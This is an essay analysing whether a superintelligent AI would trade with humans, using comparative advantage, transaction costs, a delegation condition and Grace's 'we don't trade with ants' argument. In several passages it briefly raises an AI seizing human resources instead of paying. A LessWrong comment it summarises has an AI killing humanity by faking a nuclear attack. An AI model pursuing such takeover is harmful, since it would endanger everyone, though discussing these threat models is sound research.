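# Transaction costs and communication barriers in trade between superintelligent AI and humans

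## The question and the economic ideas behind it

A party that is better than its neighbour at every kind of work can still profit from trading with that neighbour. Economists have known this since the early nineteenth century, and some writers on artificial intelligence have drawn hope from it, suggesting that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task, might buy goods and services from people instead of pushing them aside. One objection is that the AI would have to explain its requirements to slow and error-prone partners, check what they delivered and enforce their agreements, and these transaction costs might exceed the gains from the trade.

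Grace (2023) opens an essay for the research group AI Impacts with an exchange that often comes up in this dispute. One person says of advanced AI, "Perhaps it will trade with us." The other replies, "We don't trade with ants." The second speaker could mean that ants have nothing people want, that people could take what they want from ants without trading, or that nobody can bargain with an ant. Each claim needs its own evidence when applied to humans and advanced AI, and some fairly old ideas from economics help to distinguish them.

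### Comparative advantage

Gains from trade are the extra value two parties together have because they made an exchange. Much trade creates something that would not otherwise exist, because one side needs a thing done and the other can do it. Grace thinks the ant remark instead assumes that trade is a swap of objects with fixed values, in which one side can win only what the other loses. If trade only moved existing things around, a strong party might as well steal them.

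A party can have something to offer a partner who does everything better because of opportunity cost, the most valuable thing a party gives up by using a resource one way and not another. A May 2026 article on the economics site Econlib illustrates this with the weaving households of Lancashire in the 1800s. The master weaver is faster than the apprentice at both weaving and winding bobbins, and so has an absolute advantage in both jobs. Yet the apprentice winds all the bobbins, because each hour the master spent winding would be an hour away from the loom, where only a master can weave as fast as the merchant requires. The master's lead is larger at the loom than at the bobbins, so the apprentice has a comparative advantage, or lower opportunity cost, in winding. Less cloth goes unwoven for each bobbin when the apprentice winds it.

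Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) gave the example that textbooks still use. England needs 100 men working for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth, and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs only 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal still gains by importing cloth from England, because the wine that 80 of its men make buys cloth that 90 of them would have had to make. England also gains, since it exchanges cloth made by 100 men for wine that would have taken 120 of its own men to make.

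The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, carries the idea over to a future in which AI beats humans at every task, and thinks that many people could still have well-paid jobs there. His subject is employment in an economy where the AI systems have human owners. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the AI itself one of the trading parties and counts both sides' costs in energy:

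| | One hamburger | One cat video | Hamburgers forgone per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

The AI has an enormous absolute advantage in both goods. But the energy it needs to make one video would make four hamburgers, while the energy the human needs to make one video would make only one hamburger. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in cat videos. Suppose the two agree to trade two hamburgers for one video. The human uses 10,000 joules to make the video and receives two hamburgers that would have taken 20,000 joules to make, saving 10,000 joules. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and receives a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make, saving 10 joules.

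The two savings differ greatly in joules but are the same in proportion, since each side gets what it wanted for half the energy. Other exchange rates would divide the gain differently. If the AI gives *p* hamburgers for each video, it saves 20 − 5*p* joules per video and the human saves 10,000 × (*p* − 1). At one hamburger per video, the AI saves 15 joules and the human saves nothing; at four, the human saves 30,000 joules and the AI saves nothing. Any rate between one and four leaves both better off.

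Those limits come from each party's outside option, which is what it gets without a deal. Here the outside option is to make the good oneself, and neither side will accept terms worse than that. The theory of comparative advantage does not determine where the price will fall between the limits or, as the Econlib article notes, how the benefits are distributed.

The gain from trade disappears if both parties have exactly the same opportunity costs. *Will we ever run out of new jobs*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives an example. A human needs one minute to spell-check a document and two minutes to choose the colours for a plot, while an AI needs one microsecond and two microseconds. For both, choosing colours takes as long as two spell-checks, so no price leaves both better off. The discussion adds that there is no reason to expect human and AI opportunity costs to match exactly. This seems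 right, and it makes some gain from trade very likely in principle, though the gain could be tiny if the opportunity costs are close.

The argument also assumes that the AI's resources are limited, since an AI with unlimited resources would give up nothing by making its own videos. On the Econlib account, humans are limited by time and AI by compute, the processing capacity that AI systems run on. Computing time, or machine time, is therefore a sensible unit for measuring what the AI gives up, because a second spent on one job can't be spent on another. Replacing the AI's 5 and 20 joules with 5 and 20 microseconds of machine time doesn't change the hamburger arithmetic, because who should make what depends only on the ratio between the two numbers.

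### Transaction costs

In Ricardo's example of trading cloth for wine, nobody pays for the exchange itself. Later in the same chapter, he considers such a charge. Merchants of his day paid for foreign goods with bills of exchange, and sellers of these bills added a premium to cover their expenses and profit. Ricardo wrote that if the premium equalled the profit on importing cloth, the importing would stop.

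A general account of such costs came more than a century later. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies exist if, as economists said, prices direct labour and materials to their best use. A workman who moves from one department of a company to another usually goes because he is told to, not because prices have changed. Coase answered that using prices is itself costly, because a buyer has to discover the relevant prices and then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of those contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits and the employer settles the details later. This has to cost less than using the market, since the employer can always go back to buying. An AI that wanted human work would have the same choice between separate purchases and a standing arrangement, and it could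 also do the work itself.

The encyclopedia entry *Transaction Costs* criticizes Coase for not defining the term precisely in 1937 and points to his 1960 article for the missing detail. There he listed what a market transaction requires: finding out whom to deal with, telling people that one wishes to deal and on what terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. Transaction costs are the costs of these steps and of enforcing the deal.

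In *The Problem of Externality*, Dahlman (1979) sorted Coase's list of transaction costs by the phases of an exchange into search and information costs, bargaining and decision costs, and policing and enforcement costs. He had ordinary markets in mind, but the phases would be the same for an AI dealing with a human.

Search and information costs come first. The AI would have to find a person with the right skill or possession, learn how reliable that person is, and explain what it wants. Explaining may take the most time. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, an essay written in reply to Smith, argues that an AI would finish many jobs in less time than a human customer would need to explain them to a person. If so, the problem could be greater when an AI has to do the explaining, because its time is worth more.

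Bargaining and decision costs arise while the parties settle the price and conditions. The AI might spend very little machine time making an offer, but a person has to understand it, think about it and perhaps consult others, and any of the AI's work that depends on the reply is delayed until the person answers. Dahlman notes that decision costs are higher when one side of the bargain has several agents. An AI that wanted something from a town or a government, such as permission to build on its land, would have to wait while the members agreed among themselves.

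Policing and enforcement costs arise once there is a deal. The AI would need to monitor whether the human did what was agreed, and how well, and it would need some remedy for bad work. The human has the same worry about the AI but much less ability to act on it. If the AI cannot make a commitment, meaning a promise that the human has reason to expect it will keep, a sensible person may refuse the deal or insist on payment in advance. The human's difficulty in checking the AI therefore becomes a cost to the AI as well.

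Dahlman then argued that all these costs reduce to one kind, resources lost through imperfect information. A party who knew beforehand that the other would cheat could write the contract accordingly or decline to trade. A superintelligence might predict people well enough to pick reliable partners and guess what terms they would accept, so some of its costs could be lower than a human employer's. But someone would still have to tell the human what the task is and whether the AI will pay, and the human would have to absorb that information.

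Dahlman found two simpler ideas of transaction cost in the work of mathematical economists. In the first, a fixed proportion of whatever the parties trade is lost in the exchange, much like a transport cost. In the second, the exchange has a set-up cost that stays the same however much they trade. Teaching a person a task resembles a set-up cost, and an AI that needed the task done ten thousand times could spread that cost over all of them. Checking each piece of work resembles a proportional cost, which does not fall per piece as the number of pieces grows. Dahlman also observed that traders partly choose their set-up costs by choosing trades that need more or less preparation. An AI looking for something to buy from humans would presumably start with whatever took the least explaining, and the fact that one task would be hopeless to explain is weak evidence that other tasks would be too.

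### Three separate questions

With these terms one can divide the disagreement about trade between a superintelligence and humans into three questions:

- Is there a gain to share?
- Does the gain survive the transaction costs?
- Does the stronger party have a better alternative than paying?

Comparative advantage implies that trade nearly always offers some gain, but not that the gain exceeds the transaction costs. In the hamburger example, the AI saves 10 joules at the agreed price and could save at most 15 at any price the human would accept. Any energy it uses to find, instruct and check the human reduces that saving. The human saves much more, but this helps the AI only if the human can take over some of that work or accept a lower price.

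The remaining question is about power. Most trade theory sets it aside by assuming that people keep what they own, but the economic theory of conflict drops that assumption. *The Dark Side of the Force* (2001), a book on this theory, starts from the observation that people can get ahead by producing things or by taking what others have produced. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue that when economic models include conflict, comparative advantage is distorted and power determines prices. Instead of paying humans, an AI might seize what they have or replace them with something more productive, and low transaction costs would not remove the incentive to do either.

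Ricardo saw that his result depended on capital and labour not moving freely between countries. If they did, he wrote, England's capitalists and consumers in both countries would be better off with the wine and the cloth both made in Portugal. England keeps its cloth industry in his example because owners of capital are reluctant to send it abroad and entrust it to a foreign government. An AI able to put human land or energy to its own use would be like Portugal if English capital could move there, except that Ricardo's capitalists would still own their capital after the move.

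The ant remark mixes all three questions. Grace thinks people who make it usually mean that ants have nothing of value, which is a claim about the gain, and that humans could take anything valuable ants did have, which is a claim about power. Her own explanation, that humans cannot communicate with ants, is about transaction costs. Someone could therefore accept her account of ants and still be unsure about AI, because communication may be possible there and the balance of power may be just as uneven.

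The favorable result in the hamburger example depends on two assumptions. The first is that there are no transaction costs, so the human and the AI use no energy to find each other, agree on two hamburgers per video and deliver the goods. The second is that either side can decline to trade, so the human's energy stays the human's until the human decides to use it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* drops the second assumption right after the arithmetic: the AI could make 500 cat videos with the 10,000 joules that the human uses to make one.

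## When transaction costs cancel the gains from trade

The worry that transaction costs could prevent trade between a superintelligence and humans goes back at least to 2010. In the comments on *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), a LessWrong post about an essay by Goertzel, an AI researcher, someone asked why an AI should cooperate with beings that could do nothing it couldn't do itself. Another participant answered that a clever enough AI would understand comparative advantage. The reply was that comparative advantage rests on assumptions that probably fail here, including that transaction costs are small enough to leave some of the gain from trade. A superintelligence might use more resources to send a request to slow-thinking humans and receive the result than to do the job itself, perhaps because some of its processes would sit idle while it waited.

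The commenter gave no figures, but the hamburger example has some. Suppose the AI's transaction costs are *t* joules per video. At the old price of two hamburgers, the AI saved 10 joules by trading, so it stops trading at that price once *t* exceeds 10.

A lower price can keep the trade worthwhile for the AI, up to a point. If the AI gives *p* hamburgers per video, it gains 20 − 5*p* − *t* joules. When the transaction cost *t* is 12 joules, a price of one and a half hamburgers leaves the AI with a gain of half a joule and still saves the human 5,000 joules. If the human accepts barely more than one hamburger, the AI can still gain with transaction costs of almost 15 joules. Above 15 joules, no price benefits both sides, however much the human would have saved.

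The human has transaction costs too, but in this example they hardly affect the AI. If understanding the request and delivering the video takes the human 1,000 joules, the lowest acceptable price rises from 1 hamburger to 1.1, and the AI can bear 14.5 joules of transaction costs instead of 15. The AI would therefore gain by passing some of the transaction work to the human, as long as the human needs less than 2,000 times as much energy to do it as the AI would. Checking the video is harder to pass on than the rest, because the human has a reason to grade their own work generously.

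### The delegation condition

The same comparison applies to any task if one counts in machine time. Let *S* be the machine time the AI would need to do the task itself. Let *T* be the machine time that goes into explaining the task, waiting where the wait blocks other work, checking the result and repairing it. The AI also has to pay the human with something, and *P* is the machine time it needs to earn or make that payment. The AI gains by handing over the task only if

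*T* + *P* < *S*,

and its gain is *S* − *T* − *P*. In the hamburger example, with joules in place of seconds, *S* is 20 and *P* is 5*p*. A participant in the *Ben Goertzel* thread put the same condition more hopefully: the AI should cooperate if the overall price of doing so, including time and the effort of acquiring knowledge, is below the price of doing the job itself.

A job that takes a person eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, would take 28.8 seconds for an AI that works 1,000 times faster. The table's figures for *T* and *P* are illustrative, not estimates, and all amounts are in seconds of machine time.

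| Case | *S* | *T* | *P* | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1,000 times faster than the human | 28.8 | 10 | 5 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 times faster, *T* and *P* unchanged | 2.88 | 10 | 5 | −12.12 |
| 10,000 times faster, *T* and *P* a tenth as large | 2.88 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.38 |
| 10,000 times faster, one second of *T* does not shrink | 2.88 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

If *T* and *P* stay at 15 seconds together, the trade ends when the AI becomes 1,920 times faster than the human. If they fall in proportion to *S*, the trade never ends, and the AI keeps the same proportion of a shrinking saving. The costs that don't shrink as the AI improves therefore decide whether trade continues. An AI a million times faster than people at everything could still gain from hiring them if its costs of dealing with them had fallen by the same factor.

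Some of the costs should fall as the AI gets faster. If it pays in goods or services it produces, it will need less machine time to produce the payment. Writing instructions and inspecting finished work will also take less machine time, because both are computation. But the time a person takes to read and answer a question depends on the person, and if part of the machine has to sit idle until the answer comes, a faster AI loses more by waiting. The last row of the table assumes that one of the original ten seconds is spent waiting in this way. Because of that second, the trade stops being worthwhile at about 14,800 times human speed, even though the other costs keep shrinking.

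The AI may also improve unevenly. If it gets much faster at this job but only a little faster at making what the human wants in return, *S* falls more than *P*, and the trade can end even if there are no transaction costs. The human has then lost the comparative advantage in that job and would need to look for a different job.

### Costs per item and costs per contract

With only two goods, a trade cost either leaves the trade worthwhile or ends it. *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model with a Continuum of Goods* (Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson, 1977) covers a whole range of goods, ranked by how efficient one country is at making each of them relative to the other country. Without trade costs, the ratio of the two countries' wages divides the ranking at a single point, and each country makes all the goods on its side. If a fixed fraction of every shipment is lost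 on the way, goods near the dividing point become non-traded. Each country makes its own, because neither country's advantage in them is large enough to cover the loss. Goods nearer the ends of the ranking are still traded.

In the hamburger example, the AI needs 2,000 times less energy than the human to make a hamburger and 500 times less to make a video. At two hamburgers per video, one joule of the AI's energy trades for 1,000 joules of the human's. Suppose that rate stays fixed and half of everything they send each other is lost. Fixing the rate is a simplification, because the 1977 model determines the wage ratio itself. The AI now gains only from buying goods at which it is less than 500 times as efficient as the human, and the human gains only from buying goods at which the AI is more than 2,000 times as efficient. Videos and hamburgers lie exactly on those limits, so neither side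 gains from trading them. The two can still trade poems for diagnoses if the AI is only 50 times as efficient at writing poems and 100,000 times as efficient at diagnosing illness.

A proportional cost removes the trades with the smallest gains first. How many trades would remain between a superintelligence and humans depends on how uneven the AI's advantage is. If it were about equally far ahead at everything, even a modest proportional cost would put nearly all human work in the non-traded range. Current AI systems are much better at some things than at others. That unevenness would favour trade if a superintelligence shared it, but nobody knows whether it would.

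Trade can also become worthwhile if fixed costs are spread over several jobs. Suppose again that the AI is 10,000 times faster and does the eight-hour job in 2.88 seconds. *P* is half a second and *T* is still ten seconds, of which nine go into finding the person, agreeing on terms and explaining the job, and one into checking the result. Trading for a single job is a clear loss. But if one agreement and one explanation serve for *n* jobs of the same kind, the cost per job is 9/*n* + 1 + 0.5 seconds, which falls below 2.88 once *n* reaches seven. Coase's employer does much the same thing by making one contract with a worker instead of many.

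Repeating the job many times doesn't reduce the second the AI spends checking each one. At 100,000 times human speed, the AI would do the job itself in 0.288 seconds, so repetition wouldn't make delegating worthwhile unless the AI also found a faster way to check.

The AI does not always have to bear the set-up costs, because human society has already paid for a great deal of training. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a radiologist who leaves reading scans to an AI but still talks to the patient and works with the other doctors. The AI gives the radiologist its findings and doesn't have to teach medicine, since a medical school has already done that.

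In the 2010 comment, the superintelligence also deals with people itself and perhaps waits for them. A large AI could leave that to a small subsystem, as a chief executive leaves ordering office supplies to someone else. If the subsystem uses a ten-thousandth of the AI's processing capacity, a ten-minute conversation with a human uses as much processing as the whole AI can do in 0.06 seconds. The rest of the AI can do other work unless that work depends on the human's answer.

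Having a subsystem negotiate with people seems to address much of the worry about idle processes, but the subsystem has to understand both the task and the person. If it often misunderstands either, its mistakes will harm the larger system. It would also need instructions. Still, an AI would probably find it easier to brief another program than a human, and a subsystem could negotiate with many people at once.

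### Scarce computing power

Smith's March 2024 essay on jobs, which he republished with clarifications two years later, does not discuss transaction costs. His main argument seems at first to make them less important, because it implies that an AI's time will always be too valuable to spend on every task. His example is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because his own time is limited. Smith calls this limit a producer-specific constraint, meaning that it applies to one producer but not the other. He thinks the constraint for AI is computing power, since human brains and muscles use none of it.

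Smith illustrates the point with a medical appointment. In an hour, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value if the AI works as a doctor and $2,000 if it works as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the human should see the patient, although the AI is five times better at it. Smith argues that cheaper and more plentiful AI would not change this, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more of what AI does best, and the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else rises.

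In the example, the gains from trade disappear if the human doctor needs too much supervision. If instructing and checking the doctor takes a tenth of the AI's computing power, the lost engineering is worth $200, which is the entire value of the appointment even before the doctor is paid. If the AI's engineering were worth $20,000 instead of $2,000, supervision that took only a hundredth of its computing power would be too much. The human gets the job because the AI's computing power is scarce, and that scarcity also makes the AI's supervision expensive.

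In the appointment example, the AI can also leave the job undone, an option the delegation condition omits. The AI has more valuable work, so it would not see this patient even if no human doctor existed. In such cases, even if doing the job itself would take the AI much longer, delegating is worthwhile only if *T* + *P* is less than the machine time the AI would give up to have the result.

A reader of *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman's reply to Smith, granted that AI involves less transactional overhead than human workers but argued that most customers would still hire people because they couldn't afford AI. The owners of AI systems would want compensation for taking them away from research on fusion or disease. This argument is reasonable when the customer is human, because explaining the job takes only cheap human time, but it doesn't work when the customer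 is an AI that has to use its own expensive time to explain the job.

Giving machine time a price separates the two issues. If a second is worth *w* dollars, the most an AI could pay a human for a job without a loss is *w* × (*S* − *T*). With *S* at 28.8 seconds and *T* at 10, as in the first row of the table, the AI could pay up to $188 for the eight-hour job if machine time is worth $10 a second, or about 19 cents if it is worth one cent a second. Scarcity therefore affects how much the AI could pay, but if *T* is larger than *S*, the AI cannot afford to pay anything, whether computing power is scarce or not.

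Critics of Smith have raised both problems. Some argue that for a very capable AI, most human jobs would be like zipping up one's own jacket, where arranging for somebody else to do it takes far more effort than doing it. They are claiming that *T* exceeds *S*, which cannot be rebutted by pointing to a shortage of computing power. The claim is more convincing for small tasks than for large ones. Explaining what is wrong with a sentence may well take longer than correcting it, but a person can describe a year's work of looking after a forest in an afternoon.

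Others point out that an AI, unlike the venture capitalist, can be copied, so the owner of an AI that trades shares can start a second copy to see patients. Copying costs almost nothing, though each running copy takes up hardware. If running an extra copy costs one cent an hour, owners will add copies to the most profitable work until its returns fall, then to the next most profitable, and stop when the last copy earns about a cent an hour. A human has to charge less than that for the same work. This objection concerns *w* and does not address whether explaining a task takes longer than doing it.

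Smith answers that an opportunity cost remains as long as someone has to choose where to use AI. That is true, but the cost could be a cent. The result depends on whether the supply of computing hardware can keep growing, which he and Newman argued about by email in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asked why someone who cared only about material wealth would feed and house workers instead of putting everything into new chip factories. Smith replied that his argument does need a limit on AI that does not apply to humans. He had pointed to Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, but he agreed with Newman that the world could keep building factories of the previous generation.

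They ended closer together than their essays suggest. Both accepted that comparative advantage would leave people plenty of work if natural limits or government policy, such as a cap on energy for data centres, restricted how much more AI could be made. Newman doubted that a serious natural limit would appear. A participant in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise thought the main disagreement was whether AI would become so cheap and easy to scale that paying a human for any work made no sense. Another objection there was that even if comparative advantage guarantees people work, they may not earn enough to eat. At 19 cents for an eight-hour job, the delegation condition holds, but hardly anyone could live on the wage.

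### A model in which buyers run out of money

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a conclusion that seems much worse for trade. In their model of two agents, either of which may be a human or an AI, neither buys anything from the other in equilibrium unless doing so would at least double the utility per dollar for both. The model contains no transaction costs, so this threshold does not measure how large the gains must be to cover them.

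The doubling comes from the way money moves. Each agent keeps spending a fixed share of its money on the other's products and the rest on its own, and money spent on one's own products comes straight back. Agent A spends a share *p* on B's products, and B spends a share *q* on A's. The total amount of money never changes, and in the long run A holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of it. A gets utility *a* from a dollar spent on its own products and *b* from a dollar spent on B's. Its long-run utility per period is therefore

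*V* = *q*[*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*] / (*p* + *q*).

Suppose B spends all its money on A's products, so *q* = 1. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and a utility of *a*. If A buys everything from B, it holds half the money and gets a utility of *b*/2. Buying from B is therefore worthwhile only if *b* is at least 2*a*. The required ratio rises as B spends less on A, so at *q* = 1/2, *b* must be at least 3*a*.

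This result depends more on trust than on the cost of exchange. Suppose each agent starts with half the money and gets a utility of 1 per dollar from its own products and 1.5 from the other's. Without trade, each gets 0.5 per period. If each spent everything on the other's products, both would get 0.75. But if one agent stopped buying and kept selling, it would eventually get 1 while its partner got nothing. Neither can safely buy, so they forgo the gain. Even when the gains are enormous, refusing to trade remains an equilibrium in the model, because an agent that buys when the other doesn't eventually runs out of money.

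Cai and colleagues also describe three agents. The first can get 9.8 units of utility per dollar from the second and only 1 from the third. Its best plan, given what the others do, is still to spend everything on the third, because the third spends half of its own money on the first, while the second spends only one percent.

The factor of two seems to be a feature of this model, and there is little reason to add it to the delegation condition for a superintelligence and humans. Barter avoids the problem, since someone who swaps hamburgers for videos has no stock of money to lose. A contract that requires each side to spend what it earns on the other's products also avoids it, if someone can enforce the contract. In real economies, when a country is running out of money, its prices usually fall until foreigners buy from it again, a mechanism David Hume described in the eighteenth century.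 In the model, the utility a dollar buys is fixed. The agents also care only about their average utility in the very long run, so a large gain now cannot make up for a slow loss of money. Cai and colleagues leave discounting, a growing money supply and different types of products for future work.

The result for four agents is more closely related to transaction costs. Two of the agents are powerful AIs and two are humans, and the model assumes that any buyer gets more from a dollar spent on an AI's products than from a dollar spent on a human's. In every equilibrium, the AIs buy nothing from the humans. The humans then buy nothing from the AIs either, because the money they spent would never return to them.

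Comparative advantage normally keeps AIs buying human work, because humans can lower their prices until a dollar spent on their work buys more of something than a dollar spent on an AI. The model rules this out by fixing what a dollar buys. Transaction costs could rule it out in reality. If *T* alone exceeded *S* for everything people could do, an AI would get more from its own machine time than from human work, even if the humans worked for free. People who kept paying the AI for its products would slowly run out of money, unless they had something other than work to sell.

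## Why people do not trade with ants

The delegation condition works the same way when people are the stronger party and ants are the workers they might hire. People hire no ants, and Grace's essay tries to explain why. Her argument runs as follows:

- Ants could do work that people would pay for.
- People can't get most of that work by force.
- The trade doesn't happen because people and ants can't communicate.
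- AI systems can communicate with people.
- The main reason people don't trade with ants therefore won't apply to AI and people.

Grace also published the essay on LessWrong, where commenters disputed nearly every step.

### What a colony could earn

Grace lists nineteen jobs for ants. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, look for smoke or rot inside walls, track the scent of explosives, or carry glue to a crack in a pipe. They could dig a tunnel under a garden so that a plumber could push a flexible pipe through without digging up the lawn. They could also leave people's houses, which would save people the effort of killing them.

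She then estimates a wage. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. Foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, because they support others in the colony, so she raises the wage to $5 to attract them away from foraging.

Grace estimates a colony's output from meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams, so a colony could clean the floor for around $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour in the United States, so $5 would buy less than nine minutes of a cleaner's time. She thinks sweeping floors is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over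 people, and that they would do much better on skyscrapers and pipes.

These are rough guesses, and the wage and the output aren't quite consistent. At 2 milligrams per ant, 70 grams of meat a day would feed only 35,000 ants. If the meat ants lived on the carcass alone, then either a million ants could move far more than 70 grams or the cafeteria could hire 35,000 ants for about 18 cents a day. Either correction makes the ants a better bargain. But the weight of the crumbs isn't all that matters in a cafeteria, and one commenter in a later discussion worried that ants would be unhygienic.

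Even if the ants' food costs $5 a day, hiring them can be worthwhile despite some transaction costs. If a cleaner would need 30 minutes a day for the floor, and the food costs as much as 8.6 minutes of the cleaner's time, hiring the ants is worthwhile when instructing them and inspecting the floor takes the equivalent of less than about 21 minutes of the cleaner's time a day.

A person can direct a human contractor with some attention, but no amount of attention would be enough to direct ants, because nobody knows how to tell a colony what to do. The worry in the 2010 LessWrong thread was about explanations that are possible but take too much effort, whereas explaining a task to ants is impossible. The ant case therefore provides very little evidence about how the effort of explaining grows as one party becomes more intelligent than the other.

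### Work that people cannot take by force

People can take a colony's soil and its tiny stores of food, but Grace points out that they can't take its labour this way, because killing ants that could clean a pipe leaves the pipe dirty. This seems right for most of the tasks she lists, although people do get some work out of ants without asking. She notes that farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400, and a commenter added that ants harvest seeds for rooibos tea. In both cases the ants do roughly what they would have done anyway, and people arrange to benefit from it.

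A shared language would make force more useful, because people could then threaten the ants. By Grace's figures, people would have to offer the colony $5 because it could go foraging instead. If the alternative were being poisoned, the colony would presumably work for $3 worth of food, or for nothing if it could forage in its spare time. The floor would be equally clean at any of these wages, but the threat would change how the two sides divide the gain, and it could leave the ants worse off than if nobody had learned to talk to them.

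Some commenters considered whether people might pay ants to leave a house. Suppose poisoning a colony costs $20. The ants might offer to leave for $1, which would save the householder $19. One reply was that ants who believed the threat of poison would leave for free. Another commenter thought people would treat the offer as extortion, since ants clever enough to make it would also be clever enough to be blamed for invading the house. The same commenter could imagine people paying ants to vacate an empty lot where they had lived for years, although the ants might still lose more than they received.

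The commenter who proposed the $1 offer thought an AI might reason in the same way. Killing all humans would use up resources, so an AI might prefer to buy their help if they asked for less than killing them would take. Another participant doubted that killing people would take an AI many resources. It might take over the way hackers exploit a flaw in a computer, for instance by faking a nuclear attack and letting humans fight the war with their own weapons. Nobody can yet say how many resources such a plan would take or how likely it would be to fail.

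This matters for Grace's argument because her simplest example of a useful deal is close to a threat. She says that telling ants to go somewhere else or die would already do a lot of good. It would spare the ants' lives and save people the trouble of killing them. But people who received the same message from a superintelligence would lose their homes, and many would not call it trade. The example supports her claim that communication can prevent pointless killing, but it gives much less support to the hope that an AI would pay people well.

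### What ants lack besides words

Grace acknowledges that language may not be the only barrier between people and ants. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory and stable identity to keep a commitment made five minutes earlier. She thinks simple trades could work without most of these. If people could tell the ants in their house that leaving at once would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

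The honey trade would require somewhat more of the ants than she suggests. One commenter said the ants would probably come back within a week, because they don't seem able to reason about the future. The householder wants them to stay away, but if the ants responded only to the honey in front of them, the householder would have to keep paying. Another participant warned that feeding ants just produces more ants.

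A visitor to a house in Bali described how the household put out rice every day at the corners of its buildings. Ants carried the rice away, and the offerings seemed to keep them outside. To one reader, this looked like a trade in which neither side knew it was trading. A sceptic objected that the hosts had told the visitor the offerings had to do with spirits, and that he had made up the explanation about ants himself. The story is weak evidence that the offerings kept ants out, because it doesn't compare houses with and without rice. Even if they did, the household could not have used rice to ask the ants for anything else.

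Hoagy, another LessWrong commenter, thinks Grace puts too much weight on communication. Ants are physically able to do most jobs on her list but lack the minds for them. They can't coordinate toward a goal that someone else has set unless it is almost exactly what they evolved to do. On this view, the failure to communicate is really a failure to think and act flexibly enough. Hoagy adds that this problem is more likely than a mere language barrier to recur between humans and a very advanced AI.

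Ted Sanders gave the example of ants offered 5 kilograms of sugar to clean a cafeteria floor. Even if the ants understood the offer and agreed, they would still have to make a plan, motivate the other ants and recognize when the floor was clean enough. If the janitor moved the bin, they would have to work out where to take the crumbs.

Hoagy and Sanders seem right about most of the list. A perfect translator would not help much in getting ants to repair a pipe, because the ants would also need to understand what a repair is. It might help more with jobs close to their normal behaviour, such as carrying off food scraps, where people mainly lack a way to show them where to go and where to stop. So Grace's claim that communication is the obstacle holds for some ant work, but for the rest only if communication includes a good deal of understanding.

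Hoagy suggests that the problem carries over to people and AI, but this is less clear. An ordinary human cleaner does everything on Sanders's list without being told, including making plans, noticing when a job is finished and looking for the bin. People would therefore already have the understanding an AI needed for the kinds of jobs they do for one another. Hoagy's objection is stronger for work that people have never done, where a superintelligence might need a worker to make judgements about a project that no human could follow.

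In such a project the AI might still buy parts of the work. One participant could imagine trading sugar for wood with intelligent ants but not employing them in an organization, since they couldn't contribute to meetings or interpret a colleague's vague requests. Another suggested treating the ants as a contract research organization, a company that does specified laboratory work for others. A drug company can order a set of compounds from such a company without saying which disease they are for, because the supplier only has to understand the order.

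Grace similarly argues that trade would be possible even if an AI's concepts were far above ours, because the weaker side doesn't need to share all the stronger side's ideas. The same is true of human commerce, but someone has to specify the tasks, and dividing an incomprehensible project into comprehensible pieces takes work. For an AI, this work would be part of the machine time spent on explaining. One commenter noted that he was not supervising ten master's students, and would not be even if they were all smarter than he was, because delegating would take too much of his time. He and the students share a language and nearly all their concepts.

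### When the stronger party can do everything

Grace concedes that ants have one important advantage over people as potential trading partners. Ants can do many things that people cannot, such as walk through a narrow pipe, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything people can at some point. She expects that people will then be less useful to AI than ants could be to people if ants and people could communicate. She even wonders whether an AI would want to trade with ants for longer than with people, since it could probably work out how to talk to ants.

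She does not give up the argument there, for two reasons. An AI could become very powerful before it can do everything people do, leaving people a range of niche jobs for a while. And even a creature without skills can be worth talking to, because it can move out of the way when asked. Ants are useless to people partly because of what she calls "an accident of signaling systems", a problem people do not have with AI. A commenter who broadly agreed with her took little comfort in a short period of trade before people became useless. Niche jobs would delay that outcome, but how long they would last depends on how AI develops, and ants provide no evidence about that.

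Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, responded to the essay by listing four conditions. He said trade with ant colonies would work if and only if all four held. The table applies each condition to ants and to people.

| Condition for trade | Ant colonies trading with people | People trading with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger side can communicate cheaply with the weaker | No | In words, yes; how much machine time it would take is unknown |
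| The weaker side keeps its bargains | Apparently not | Many people do, but some would not |
| The stronger side can find useful tasks that the weaker does reliably | Only a few, close to instinct | Yes, for work people already do |
| The stronger side can't build technology that does the work with fewer resources | True for some jobs | False, according to Yudkowsky |

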